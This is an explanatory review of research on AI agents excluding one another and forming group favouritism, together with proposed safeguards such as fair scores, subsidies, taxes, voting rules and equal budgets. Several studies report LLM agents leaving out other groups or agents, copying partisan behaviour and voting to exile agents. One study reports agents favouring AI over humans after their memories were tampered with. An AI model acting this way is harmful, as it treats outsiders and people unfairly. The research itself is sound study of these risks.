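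Hughes and colleagues trained agents to play a three-player game with chips. Ordinary learning agents never formed an alliance. They learned to throw their chips away, and all three tied. Hughes and colleagues then let agents sign contracts, which the game enforced whenever two agents proposed the same exchange. Two agents with contracts consistently beat a third that could not sign them. When all three could sign, they competed for partners. Alliances also formed when the game penalised agents for breaking a contract instead of enforcing it, and in these alliances two agents got 1/2 each and the third got 0.

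Hughes and colleagues compare the flow of chips to economic activity, and note that this is a toy model. But the prize was always 1, so contracts created no additional payoff for the three agents as a group. Contracts let two partners trust each other, and the third agent was worse off. Before contracts, the agents' inability to trust one another had protected all of them from exclusion.

The other study, *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020), trained agents to form teams. Each of five agents had a weight, usually around 6. A team needed a total weight of at least 15 to win the reward, and agents outside the winning team got nothing. An agent chosen at random proposed a team and a division of the reward, and every proposed member had to accept.

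After 500,000 practice games, the agents received an average of 0.203 of the reward. In the same position, a hand-written program that divided rewards in proportion to weight got 0.178, and one that used Shapley values got 0.185. The learning agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values, but were more equal than those values when some agents were much stronger than others.

Bachrach and colleagues treat the Shapley value as a standard of fairness, but an average can be fair by that standard even if every game leaves someone out. In Baron and Ferejohn's game, too, all five players expect 0.2 beforehand, and two of them then get nothing. These losses may even out if agents form new teams every day, but not if they divide up something important only once.

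Bachrach and colleagues also tried a version in which agents had to move across a grid to meet. The strongest agent's share fell sharply when it started further away, because the weaker agents had time to form a team before it arrived.

### Language-model agents

Two recent studies of language models in groups measured surplus and stability, but not exclusion. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that agents based on language models such as GPT-4o achieved 62% of the surplus in a trading game, compared with 59% for people. These are totals, so they don't show whether any player was left without a share. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested a prompting method on three models over 2,400 episodes and found that it made coalitions more stable. But a stable coalition can still leave some agents with nothing, as some allocations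 in the core do.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) measured exclusion more directly. GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a final offer from eight plans, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff. Ali counted a result as "harmful exclusion" if the plan that passed gave any group less than its fallback.

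In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted, and only one plan on each menu would have benefited all three. Ali ran each of these games twice under each voting rule, once with the representatives' messages visible and once without. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone.

Harmful exclusion was common under majority rule in these games. In six other games, the groups' interests were aligned, and the representatives always adopted the plan that was best for everyone. Ali designed the conflict menus to contain tempting plans that hurt one group, so 15 out of 24 is not an estimate of how often agents exclude one another in ordinary use. The same model played all three roles, and a group of different models might behave differently.

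The results under unanimity do not fit the theory. A self-interested proposer who needs every vote should offer a plan everyone will accept, but GPT-4.1 rarely did. Ali looked into this with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 60 games with four plans each. In one game, the fallback paid 41 to the proposer and 42 to each of the others. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51 to the proposer, 58 to itself and 60 to the third group. The proposer instead offered one that paid them 77, 33 and 71 respectively. The second representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback.

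The proposer therefore ended with 41, when it could have had 51 or 57 from two other plans that benefited everyone. This outcome was typical. Even when reminded that all three votes were necessary, the groups agreed in only 6 of the 60 games on a plan that benefited everyone. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. A proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan in about 30 games.

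Self-interest explains why an agent would leave out another whose vote it doesn't need, but it doesn't explain these offers, which lowered the proposer's score too. The model seems to have picked the plan with the highest payoff for itself without predicting that the losing side would block it. A model that reasoned better about the other votes would probably include everyone more often under unanimity, but under majority rule the same ability could help it find the partners who would accept the least and leave the others out.

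## Group favouritism among language-model agents

In the bulk-discount example, A and B gain by leaving out C, whoever C is. Agents may also leave others out because they belong to a different group, even when they gain nothing by it. Many attributes could divide AI agents into such groups, including the company that built them, the model they run on and the firm they work for.

Psychologists study group favouritism in people with the minimal-group experiment, which Henri Tajfel developed around 1970. The experimenter assigns people to groups at random, then asks each person to divide rewards between a member of their own group and a member of the other. People often favour their own group, even though the groups are meaningless and favouring one earns them nothing.

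### Labels and shared history

An agent might favour its group because of the group's label or because of how the members have treated one another. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) separates these two causes. Eight agents, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, play ten rounds. In each round, every agent divides ten points between two others, one from each group, and keeps a log of what it gave and received. Each agent then makes a series of one-off decisions about how to divide ten more points, with no memory of the earlier decisions in the series. Chen ran the experiment on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

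Chen measures favouritism as the points an agent gives to the candidate from its own group minus the points it gives to the other candidate. An agent that gives them 7 and 3 points respectively has a favouritism of 4. The label effect is the rise in favouritism when an agent with no log can see the group labels. The history effect is the further rise when the agent also has its log.

The agent had to give away all ten points in one version of the task and could keep as many as it liked in the other.

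| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

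In the free version, the agent can only divide the points between two recipients, and without a log the label is the main difference between them. The prompt also told the agent, "you receive nothing either way". When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of all-or-nothing splits by gpt-4.1-mini fell from over half to 25%. These splits disappeared when Chen let the agent keep points. It kept about four and divided the rest more evenly.

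History had little effect in the free version partly because the label had already produced so much favouritism. For gpt-5.6-terra, the label effect was 9.57 out of 10, which left almost no room for more. This explanation works less well for gpt-4.1-mini, whose label effect of 6.23, a split of roughly 8 and 2, did leave room for more.

In the version where agents could keep points for themselves, the log also made them more generous. They kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without it, depending on the model, but nearly all the models kept less than 3 with it. Greater generosity therefore explains some of the history effect. An agent that gives 4 points to its own group and 2 to the other shows favouritism of 2. If it gives 6 and 3 instead, the proportions are the same but its favouritism rises to 3. However, the proportions also changed, and some models ended up giving nothing to the other group.

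The history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. Having a log raised gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism by 3.49 points even when both candidates were newcomers it knew only by their labels. An outsider can therefore be passed over because of how two groups behaved before it arrived.

Hiding the group labels did not stop agents from favouring members they already knew, because the agents remembered who belonged to which group. When Chen also gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models.

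These results depend on how the prompt is worded. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect for gpt-4.1-mini fell from 3.77 to −0.10. The effect stayed above 2 for nine stronger models in all four wordings Chen tried, so these models provide the main evidence for a history effect. The label effect stayed small in every wording as long as giving reduced the giver's own payoff.

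The points also bought nothing, so the cost existed only as a description in a prompt. The experiment shows that models respond to a described cost, but an agent spending its principal's money might behave differently.

### Histories that reverse favouritism

To find out which parts of the history mattered, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, which set the group against the individual, each group favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and the candidate from the other group had been generous. The table shows the agents' favouritism under each script in the costly version, with labels hidden.

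| Scripted history | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-5.6-terra | gpt-6-astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favours itself | 5.97 | 8.96 | 5.61 | 5.74 | 0.83 |
| Everyone splits evenly | 1.15 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Own group favours the other | −5.04 | −9.01 | −6.72 | −5.91 | −3.23 |
| Stingy insider, generous outsider | 4.31 | −8.85 | −7.51 | −4.80 | −4.02 |

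An even history nearly erased favouritism, and a history in which the agent's own group favoured the other side reversed it on every model.

In games with real logs, gpt-6-astra split the points 5 and 5 in 590 of 592 replies, so it looked impartial, but it had only seen other copies of itself splitting evenly. When it saw scripted partisan groups, it became partisan too, as did Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model that seems fair when tested among copies of itself may therefore behave differently among agents that already take sides. Claude Opus 5.5 was more resistant. It copied favouritism towards the other group but showed little towards its own.

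An individual's record could outweigh group membership. The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider, while the four smallest still gave more to the insider. When Chen displayed the group labels in this test, some mid-sized models moved back towards favouring their own group. For example, gpt-4.1 went from −1.6 to 0.5.

A good record can therefore protect an outsider, but only if others know about it and can keep track of it. A newcomer has no record, and on most models, agents gave about 1 point to a partner that had just switched into their group and about 9 to an established member. Bad records also mostly affected only the individual. After one member cheated, agents on 14 of the 15 models gave that member nothing but treated the rest of its group almost exactly as before.

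### Bias or conformity

Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do and have no lasting attachment to the group itself. The reversals are strong evidence for this, because an agent with a fixed preference for its own group would not start favouring the other. Agents also left groups that mistreated them. In one experiment, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along. On 14 of the 15 models, at least 92% of the victims gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave when given the chance.

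But conformity can't explain how favouritism begins, because before the first round agents have labels but no behaviour to copy. The label effect was about 2 points on most models when giving left the giver with less, and much larger when it didn't. A modest preference in the first round could become the pattern that agents copy later. This would also explain why gpt-6-astra, which had no label effect, never developed favouritism in live games. If so, labels matter more in practice than the small label effect suggests, because they help shape the behaviour that agents later copy.

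The difference between bias and conformity matters mainly for prevention, since agents that copy what they see might also copy an egalitarian norm.

### Humans as the other group

The same kind of favouritism could harm people if agents came to see AI as their own group and humans as the other. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 agents built on gpt-4o-mini. Each agent chose among 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. Option 1 was best for the recipient from the agent's own group, option 7 was an even split, and option 13 was best for the other recipient. The agent itself received nothing.

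In the version where each point one recipient gained was a point the other lost, the agents' chosen option averaged 4.17 when the recipients came from different groups and close to 7 when both came from the same group. When Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the average for recipients from different groups rose to 6.72 and the favouritism disappeared.

This protection depended on the agents believing that the humans were real. When Wang and colleagues tampered with the agents' stored profiles and memories to make them doubt this, the average fell to 2.88, showing more favouritism than between two groups of AI agents. They conclude that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly but applies it only when it thinks a human is present. No humans took part in this experiment, so the agents' doubts were correct. The danger is that someone could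 create the same doubts in an agent dealing with real people.

Giving was free in this study. In Chen's experiment, the label effect for the same model was 2.72 when giving was free and 1.53 when it was costly, which suggests that a cost would reduce the favouritism. However, an agent that assigns appointments or sorts job applications hands out things it could not keep for itself, so the free version may better predict how it would behave.

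### Preferring a wrong answer from a similar agent

Agents can also discount what outsiders know. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a persona, such as a software engineer who values evidence, and asked it a multiple-choice question. The agent then received answers from two others, one with a similar persona and one with a different one, and answered again. The study used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

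In one test, both of the other agents gave wrong answers. For questions that the agent had answered correctly on its own, Lei and colleagues measured how much more often it switched to the similar agent's answer than to the dissimilar one's. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the gap was 4.3 percentage points when the two personas differed only slightly in their similarity to the agent's own, and 20.8 points when that difference was largest.

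In another test, only one of the two agents had the correct answer. With the largest difference in similarity, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.0% when the similar agent was right and 58.0% when the dissimilar agent was right. Hiding the personas reduced the favouritism to near zero.

A persona can also indicate expertise, which makes these results harder to interpret. In the paper's sample prompt, a software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist, and trusting the data scientist on a technical question may be sensible. Lei and colleagues used many personas, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also told the agents to answer without showing reasoning, and agents that worked through the question first might rely less on who had answered.

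The effect was smaller when the agent heard from only one other agent. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 38.3% of the time when it came from a similar agent and 30.8% of the time when it came from a dissimilar one, so most of the influence came from hearing a wrong answer, regardless of which agent gave it.

Members who discount outsiders in this way may turn away a dissimilar agent even when including it would benefit them, because they underestimate what it can add.

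### Voting agents out

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents vote members out, using up to five families of models, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In every round, each agent had to name another to remove, and the group removed an agent if it received about two-thirds of the votes. All the agents won if the group shrank to a set size in time, and an agent lost nothing by being removed.

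The researchers varied whether agents could see labels showing which family each agent belonged to. They then grouped the agents by how often one agent's vote matched the vote another agent had just reported to it, and scored how closely these groups matched the families, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (an exact match). The scores were between 0.02 and 0.08 without visible labels and between 0.55 and 0.76 with them.

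The agents were responding to the labels rather than to real similarities between the models. When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the labels so that each agent had the wrong one, the scores for the displayed labels were still between 0.55 and 0.69, while the scores for the true families were no higher than 0.29. Arbitrary colours also divided the agents, with scores as high as 0.95.

These scores show who voted with whom, but not whether agents voted out members of other groups more often than members of their own. Some messages suggest that agents tried to do so. For example, a Gemma-labelled agent proposed removing a GPT-labelled agent to cut that group from three members to two while the other groups kept three.

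The voting might not reflect a preference for one's own group. The rules forced agents to agree on someone to remove and gave them little basis for choosing, so labels were a convenient way to coordinate. If agents used them that way, it worked badly, since 82.5% of groups of 12 succeeded without labels and only 50% with them. The game also ran for many rounds, so agents could have followed the labels at first and later copied the divisions they saw, as in Chen's experiment.

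Agents can also vote one another out when there are no groups. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a fishery, propose laws written as code, and pass them by majority vote. In some games, the fishery could not feed all five. Across the standard games, 16.9% of the proposed laws would have exiled an agent named on the ballot, but only 1.6% of these passed.

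Rehm then took one exile law and varied how the ballot presented it to eight models. The share of votes in favour was 8.3% when the ballot named the agent and the law would remove it immediately, and 54.7% when the ballot named nobody and the removal would come later. Most voters understood that the law in the second version would remove an agent, since about two-thirds or more of their written reasons mentioned the removal.

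The prompt's wording also affected how agents voted on exile. When the fishery could not feed everyone, 91% of agents voted for a law removing themselves if the prompt included a note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% if the note was about self-interest. A note that removal required evidence and a prior warning cut support for exiling another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note that the exiled agent would not survive cut it by only 10.

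With swings this large, no single percentage from these experiments is a good forecast of how often agents will exclude one another. The swings also suggest that whoever writes the ballot in a real system could make exclusion much more likely by leaving out the name of the agent that the vote would remove.

Rehm also gave some groups a shared reserve of 100 units, enough to feed all five agents for nearly three rounds. These groups almost stopped proposing exile, and in 10 of 40 games they redistributed the reserve so that all five agents survived to the end.

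## Safeguards against exclusion

Few groups have a reserve large enough to support every member, so designers have looked for other ways to stop agents from excluding one another. The simplest is a rule for dividing the gains.

### Dividing the gains

In the example of the three shops, any pair saves 300 and all three together save 360. If a designer tells the shops' agents to maximise total savings, this favours including everyone. It doesn't determine how the savings are divided, because shares of 180, 180 and 0 have the same total as 120 each.

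Nash welfare multiplies the agents' shares instead of adding them. A split of 120 each among three agents scores 120 × 120 × 120 = 1,728,000, while a split of 180, 180 and 0 scores zero. Any split that leaves someone with nothing therefore scores lower than any split that gives everyone something. Maximizing Nash welfare also gives a share to an agent that contributes nothing. If A and B can earn 12 together and C adds nothing, the product is highest when each of the three gets 4, whereas the Shapley value gives C nothing.

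The sum and the product belong to one family of scores, which *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) writes as follows for N agents with payoffs v₁ to v_N:

score = ((v₁^(1−α) + … + v_N^(1−α)) / N)^(1/(1−α))

The designer chooses α. When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1, the score approaches the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the payoff of the worst-off agent. The table compares an unequal split of 360 with an equal split of 300.

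| Score | 200, 100 and 60 | 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 120 | 100 |
| Geometric mean (α → 1) | 106 | 100 |
| α = 2 | 95 | 100 |
| Worst-off agent (α → ∞) | 60 | 100 |

Maximizing Nash welfare still selects the larger total here, while a designer who chose α = 2 would give up 60 for equality.

Nash welfare depends heavily on the baseline from which gains are measured. In bargaining, the parties' gains over the disagreement point are usually multiplied together. If A and B have already formed a pair that lowers C's payoff by 90, the product is highest when all three gain equally from letting C in. C then gets −40, the same as when it joined late in the earlier example.

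A designer can also apply the product to influence instead of payoffs, as *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) does. Suppose A and B favour one plan and C favours another. Majority rule would always pick A and B's plan. Maximising the product of the three agents' shares in the decision gives A and B's plan a probability of 2/3 and C's plan 1/3. C's share can't fall to zero, because an equal division of influence is always possible and has a positive product. This works well for choices that recur, such as whose job runs first. If the group chooses only once, C still has a two-in-three chance of losing everything at stake.

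### Making it worthwhile to stay

A fair division is of little use if some members would rather leave. If A and B receive 120 each, they can still leave and take 150 each. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (2011) describes this problem in services where users' computers help distribute content. Dividing the proceeds by Shapley value can work with one content provider, but with two or more, the full coalition doesn't form, so nobody receives the fair shares the rule assigns.

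One solution is outside money. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) consider a sponsor who offers a group a payment on condition that nobody leaves. The cost of stability is the smallest payment that keeps the group together. The three shops need a total of 450 to ensure that no pair can earn more by leaving, but they have only 360, so the cost of stability is 90.

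The other solution is to make leaving less attractive, which Zick, Polukarov and Jennings (2013) study in *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games*. If a breakaway pair must pay a tax of 60, it has 240 left, the same amount two shops get by staying.

| | Each shop's share if all three stay | Each shop's share in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 120 | 150 |
| Subsidy of 90 | 150 | 150 |
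| Tax of 60 on a pair | 120 | 120 |

The subsidy of 90 exceeds the 60 that including C adds to the total savings, so a sponsor who had to recover it from those extra savings would lose 30. If leaving C out also costs C 90 in lost profit, inclusion is worth 150, which is enough to cover the subsidy. The subsidy rises as the outsider's contribution falls, reaching 150 if C adds nothing, so the agents most likely to need this protection are the most expensive to protect. Large groups can require much larger subsidies. For games in which groups never lose by merging, Bachrach and colleagues prove that the cost of stability is at most √n − 1 times what all n agents earn together, and that some games come close to this limit. For 100 agents, the limit is nine times their total earnings.

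The tax looks cheaper because nobody pays it as long as everyone stays. But it requires an authority that can detect side deals and collect from those who make them. Zick and colleagues consider such taxes undesirable in general, so they look for the smallest ones that work. A group could also use the threat of a tax to keep a member who has good reason to leave.

### Charging agents for the harm they do

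A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their actions do to others. If A and B's discount costs C 90, they owe 90 in tax. That leaves them with 210, or 105 each, which is less than the 120 each would get by including C. If C only misses out on savings, A and B have done no harm, so they owe nothing and will still leave C out. The tax therefore addresses only the first form of exclusion.

*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trains an AI system to set such taxes for other learning agents. This tax planner observes what all the agents do, takes a percentage of each agent's reward and hands the proceeds back as allowances. Its own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, minus a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance.

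One test of the planner used a game called Escape Room, in which an agent earns a reward of 10 by opening a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. With three agents, two must pull the lever so that the third can leave. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed completely, since none would accept a loss to let another escape. With the planner, the agents reached the highest possible total reward. The planner reduced the reward of the agent that escaped and gave extra reward to the ones that pulled the lever.

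In the game Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if waste builds up, and cleaning earns nothing. In one example with five agents, the planner's taxes led one agent to clean full time, two to clean and pick, and two to pick full time. The full-time pickers paid heavy taxes, and the full-time cleaner received a large allowance. Without the allowance, the cleaner would have earned nothing, even though the other agents' income depended on its work.

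Hua and colleagues define harm as the gap between the best total the agents could reach and the total they reach given what one agent does. By this measure, leaving C out does 60 of harm, even if C loses nothing, because the three shops together save 60 less. In this case, a charge of 60 is just enough to keep the three together. If all three could save only 330, the charge would be 30, but it would take a charge of 80 to keep them together. So a charge for lost efficiency can protect outsiders who would add a lot to the group's savings, but not those who would add little.

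The planner also counts only the rewards of agents in the system. If those agents were sellers and their customers were not included, a planner trained this way would help the sellers keep prices high. Someone has to decide whose losses count before the taxes can protect anyone. The planner also worked by changing the rewards that the agents learned from. Firms that train their own agents would have to agree to this or pay the taxes in real money.

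In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) point out that a Pigouvian tax requires a central authority that knows the price of the harm fairly accurately and can enforce payment. They describe two alternatives that need less information.

In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each agent reports how much it values each possible outcome, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value. Each agent pays the amount by which its presence lowered the total for the others. For example, if two agents want the same delivery slot and value it at 10 and 7, the first gets it and pays 7, which is what the second lost. No agent can gain by misreporting its own values. But someone who never submits a report affects neither the outcome nor the payments.

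In a cap-and-trade system, an authority issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one unit of harm, and agents trade them. In theory, the result is efficient if trading costs nothing. The authority doesn't need to know the price of the harm, but it must choose the cap and decide who initially receives the permits. An efficient result can still leave the people who bear the harm without compensation.

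### Training agents on a fair objective

Instead of taxing selfish agents, developers can train agents to pursue a fair outcome. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) distinguishes methods that build fairness into the score, as Nash welfare does, from methods that measure inequality separately and combine it with the total.

Another score of the first kind is the generalised Gini function, which *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes among its objectives. It ranks the agents from worst-off to best-off and adds up their weighted payoffs, with the largest weight on the worst-off. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three shops score 120 if they split 360 equally. If A and B pair up and leave C with nothing, the score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 150 + 0.2 × 150 = 75.

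Agents trained on these objectives can divide rewards more equally without losing much total reward. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) showed this for the α family of scores in Cleanup and in CommonHarvest, a game about a shared resource.

Such objectives usually apply to each agent's expected reward over many games, so they can miss exclusion in any single game. They also require the developers to control how all the agents are trained, which is the larger difficulty. In an open market, each firm wants an agent that serves that firm's interests. If A's agent values C's share and B's agent doesn't, B can look for another partner, and A's principal may ask why its agent gave money away.

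### Redistribution designed by an AI system

The people affected could also choose the rule. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a redistribution rule that people would vote for. Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among them.

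The researchers compared the AI's rule with three others. A strict egalitarian rule pays everyone equally. A libertarian rule returns each player's contribution plus 60%. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so giving 2 out of 2 counts as much as giving 10 out of 10. Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute 2 of 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

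| Rule | Paid to the richest player | Paid to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each of these rules has a problem. Under the strict egalitarian rule, players can benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, if everyone contributed everything, the richest player would put in 10 coins and get back only 6.4. In the experiment, the poorer players learned to contribute more under this rule, but the richest player did not.

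The AI system learned by trial and error with neural networks trained to imitate human players. Its rule was mostly liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When new groups of people voted, it won 66.2% of the vote against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. When wealth was most unequal, it did not differ reliably from the liberal egalitarian rule.

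This rule protected poor players who contributed, but gave almost nothing to players who could have contributed and didn't. Every player had at least 2 coins, so the game did not test how to treat someone with nothing to contribute, for whom the fraction contributed is undefined (zero divided by zero).

Koster and colleagues also trained a second AI system, using simulated players that maximised their own winnings instead of imitating people. When wealth was unequal, its rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. Overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the first system's rule. Neglecting the richest player hurt the others only because that player controlled much of the money, so a minority whose contributions nobody needed would not have had the same protection.

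Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective, much as laws do. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to calling their method Democratic AI and describes it as essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning. A later review by several of the Democratic AI researchers, *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), accepts that voting alone is a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representation. It adds that participants might manipulate such a system by changing their behaviour while it is learning, and that AI-designed mechanisms are not ready for real use.

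### Majority rule and unanimity

One remedy for majorities neglecting minorities is to require more votes. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined people choosing a voting rule before they know which side of future votes they will be on. Requiring more votes reduces the harm each person can expect from being outvoted, which reaches zero at unanimity. But it also increases the effort of reaching agreement, which rises steeply near unanimity because every member can then hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimises the sum of the expected harm and the effort.

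Baron and Ferejohn's game of five patient players dividing a sum of 1 illustrates the trade-off. The last column gives the cost of stability, which Bachrach and colleagues calculate as n/q − 1 when n players have equal votes and q of them can take the whole sum.

| Votes needed | Players left with nothing | Proposer's share | Players needed to block | Cost of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.67 |
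| 4 of 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Unanimity looks ideal by most of these measures, but the model assumes that delay does no harm. If delay is harmful, a member that can wait longer than the others may use its veto to extract concessions from them. Agents may also fail to agree, as they usually did under unanimity in Ali's experiment.

Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want larger majorities for decisions that could seriously harm them. A group of agents might therefore schedule routine work by simple majority but require near-unanimity to expel a member.

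Another possibility is a guaranteed minimum. Suppose each of the five players receives 0.1 automatically and a majority divides the remaining 0.5. By the same reasoning as before, the proposer ends up with 0.4, two partners with 0.2 each and the other two with 0.1 each. Everyone gets something without anyone having a veto. But the minimum protects the two who lose out only if the same simple majority can't abolish it. None of these voting rules helps non-members, such as customers and rejected applicants, because they have no vote.

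### Equal budgets in agent markets

People who would never be admitted to a coalition can still take part in a market if they have something to spend. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid on shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue.

The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal budgets bidding for all of a society's resources. The result passes Dworkin's envy test if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each. One spends 80 on a beachfront room for a busy weekend, and the other takes a cheaper room and keeps 70 credits for later. If neither would swap, the outcome is fair by this test, even though one has the better room.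 An agent could also accept credits for giving up a booking and spend them on something its user cares about more.

Every bidder gets the same budget whatever it contributes, so a bidder with nothing to offer the others still has 100 credits, which neither the core nor the Shapley value would give it. Equal budgets also make it harder for a group to shut one bidder out completely, because outbidding that bidder uses up the group's own credits. In repeated auctions with artificial credits, an agent can guarantee itself at least half of what it would ideally get from its fair share, however the others bid.

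Tomašev and colleagues present this as an untested proposal and discuss its weaknesses. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys, so equal budgets don't produce equal bargaining power. People who have no agent, or don't want one to act for them, need other protection. Making an allocation fair can also lower its total value, a loss economists call the price of fairness.

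Their paper also discusses exchanging agent currencies for ordinary money, which could undo the scheme's equal budgets. If users can buy and sell credits, the rich will have larger budgets, and the poor may sell their credits to pay the rent. A ban on trading would keep the budgets equal but would also prevent some exchanges that both sides want.

### Rules of entry

All these arrangements assume that an agent can join. The first obstacle may be technical. Open protocols help by giving agents from different makers a common way to communicate. Agent2Agent, for example, connects agents to one another, and the Model Context Protocol connects them to tools and data. But a firm can support both protocols and still refuse every request from a competitor's agent.

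A duty not to discriminate goes further by requiring a firm to deal with comparable agents on the same terms. It works best against open refusals. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's new terms for WhatsApp, which stopped other companies from offering general-purpose AI assistants through WhatsApp's business tools while Meta's own assistant remained available in the app. A firm can evade the duty with a rule that looks neutral, such as a required response time that only its own agents can meet. Regulators then have to judge whether the rule has a real purpose.

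In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision about whether to let them in. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Stores have good reason to want to know which visitors are automated, since some may be fraudulent, but identification also makes exclusion easier if a store can turn away any agent it recognises. A reasonable compromise would require agents to identify themselves and require stores that refuse them to give a reason that can be challenged.

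Tomašev and colleagues suggest that markets may need credentials, registration and monitoring for agents. Each of these can keep out fraud, but can also exclude small developers that can't afford to comply.

Limits on exclusive deals address another obstacle, contracts that shut out latecomers. Suppose A and B's contract forbids either of them to order with anyone else. C then can't join them later, even though that would save another 60. Banning the clause lets C in and recovers those savings. But A and B still have the same reason to pair up first, and C still gets less for joining late, so the division remains unfair.

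### Norms and records

An agent that gains entry may still face favouritism. In Chen's experiments, favouritism nearly vanished when agents had seen everyone split evenly, and stronger models gave more weight to an individual's good record than to its group. These results suggest that starting a group with even-handed behaviour and letting everyone see how each member has acted would be an easy safeguard.

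Such a norm has to be in place early, because some models pick up a pattern quickly. In Chen's study, gpt-5.6-luna and gpt-5.6-terra reached their full level of favouritism after seeing only two rounds of history. The behaviour of others can also matter more than an agent's own. The favouritism of gpt-6-astra was 0.2 points when it saw only its own past favouritism, compared with 5.0 when it saw only that of others. A few partisan agents might therefore make an even-handed group partisan, though Chen didn't test that.

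Favouritism also depends on what agents can see about one another. When Chen displayed each agent's wealth next to its name, gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism was 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 when wealth was hidden. Some measures that strengthen a group, however, may harm outsiders. After two members had mistreated an agent, a public reprimand from the rest of the group did the most to restore the victim's attachment to it. But the victim's favouritism towards its own group also rose; for gpt-5.6-terra, it was 9.3 points after a reprimand and 2.3 when nobody intervened.

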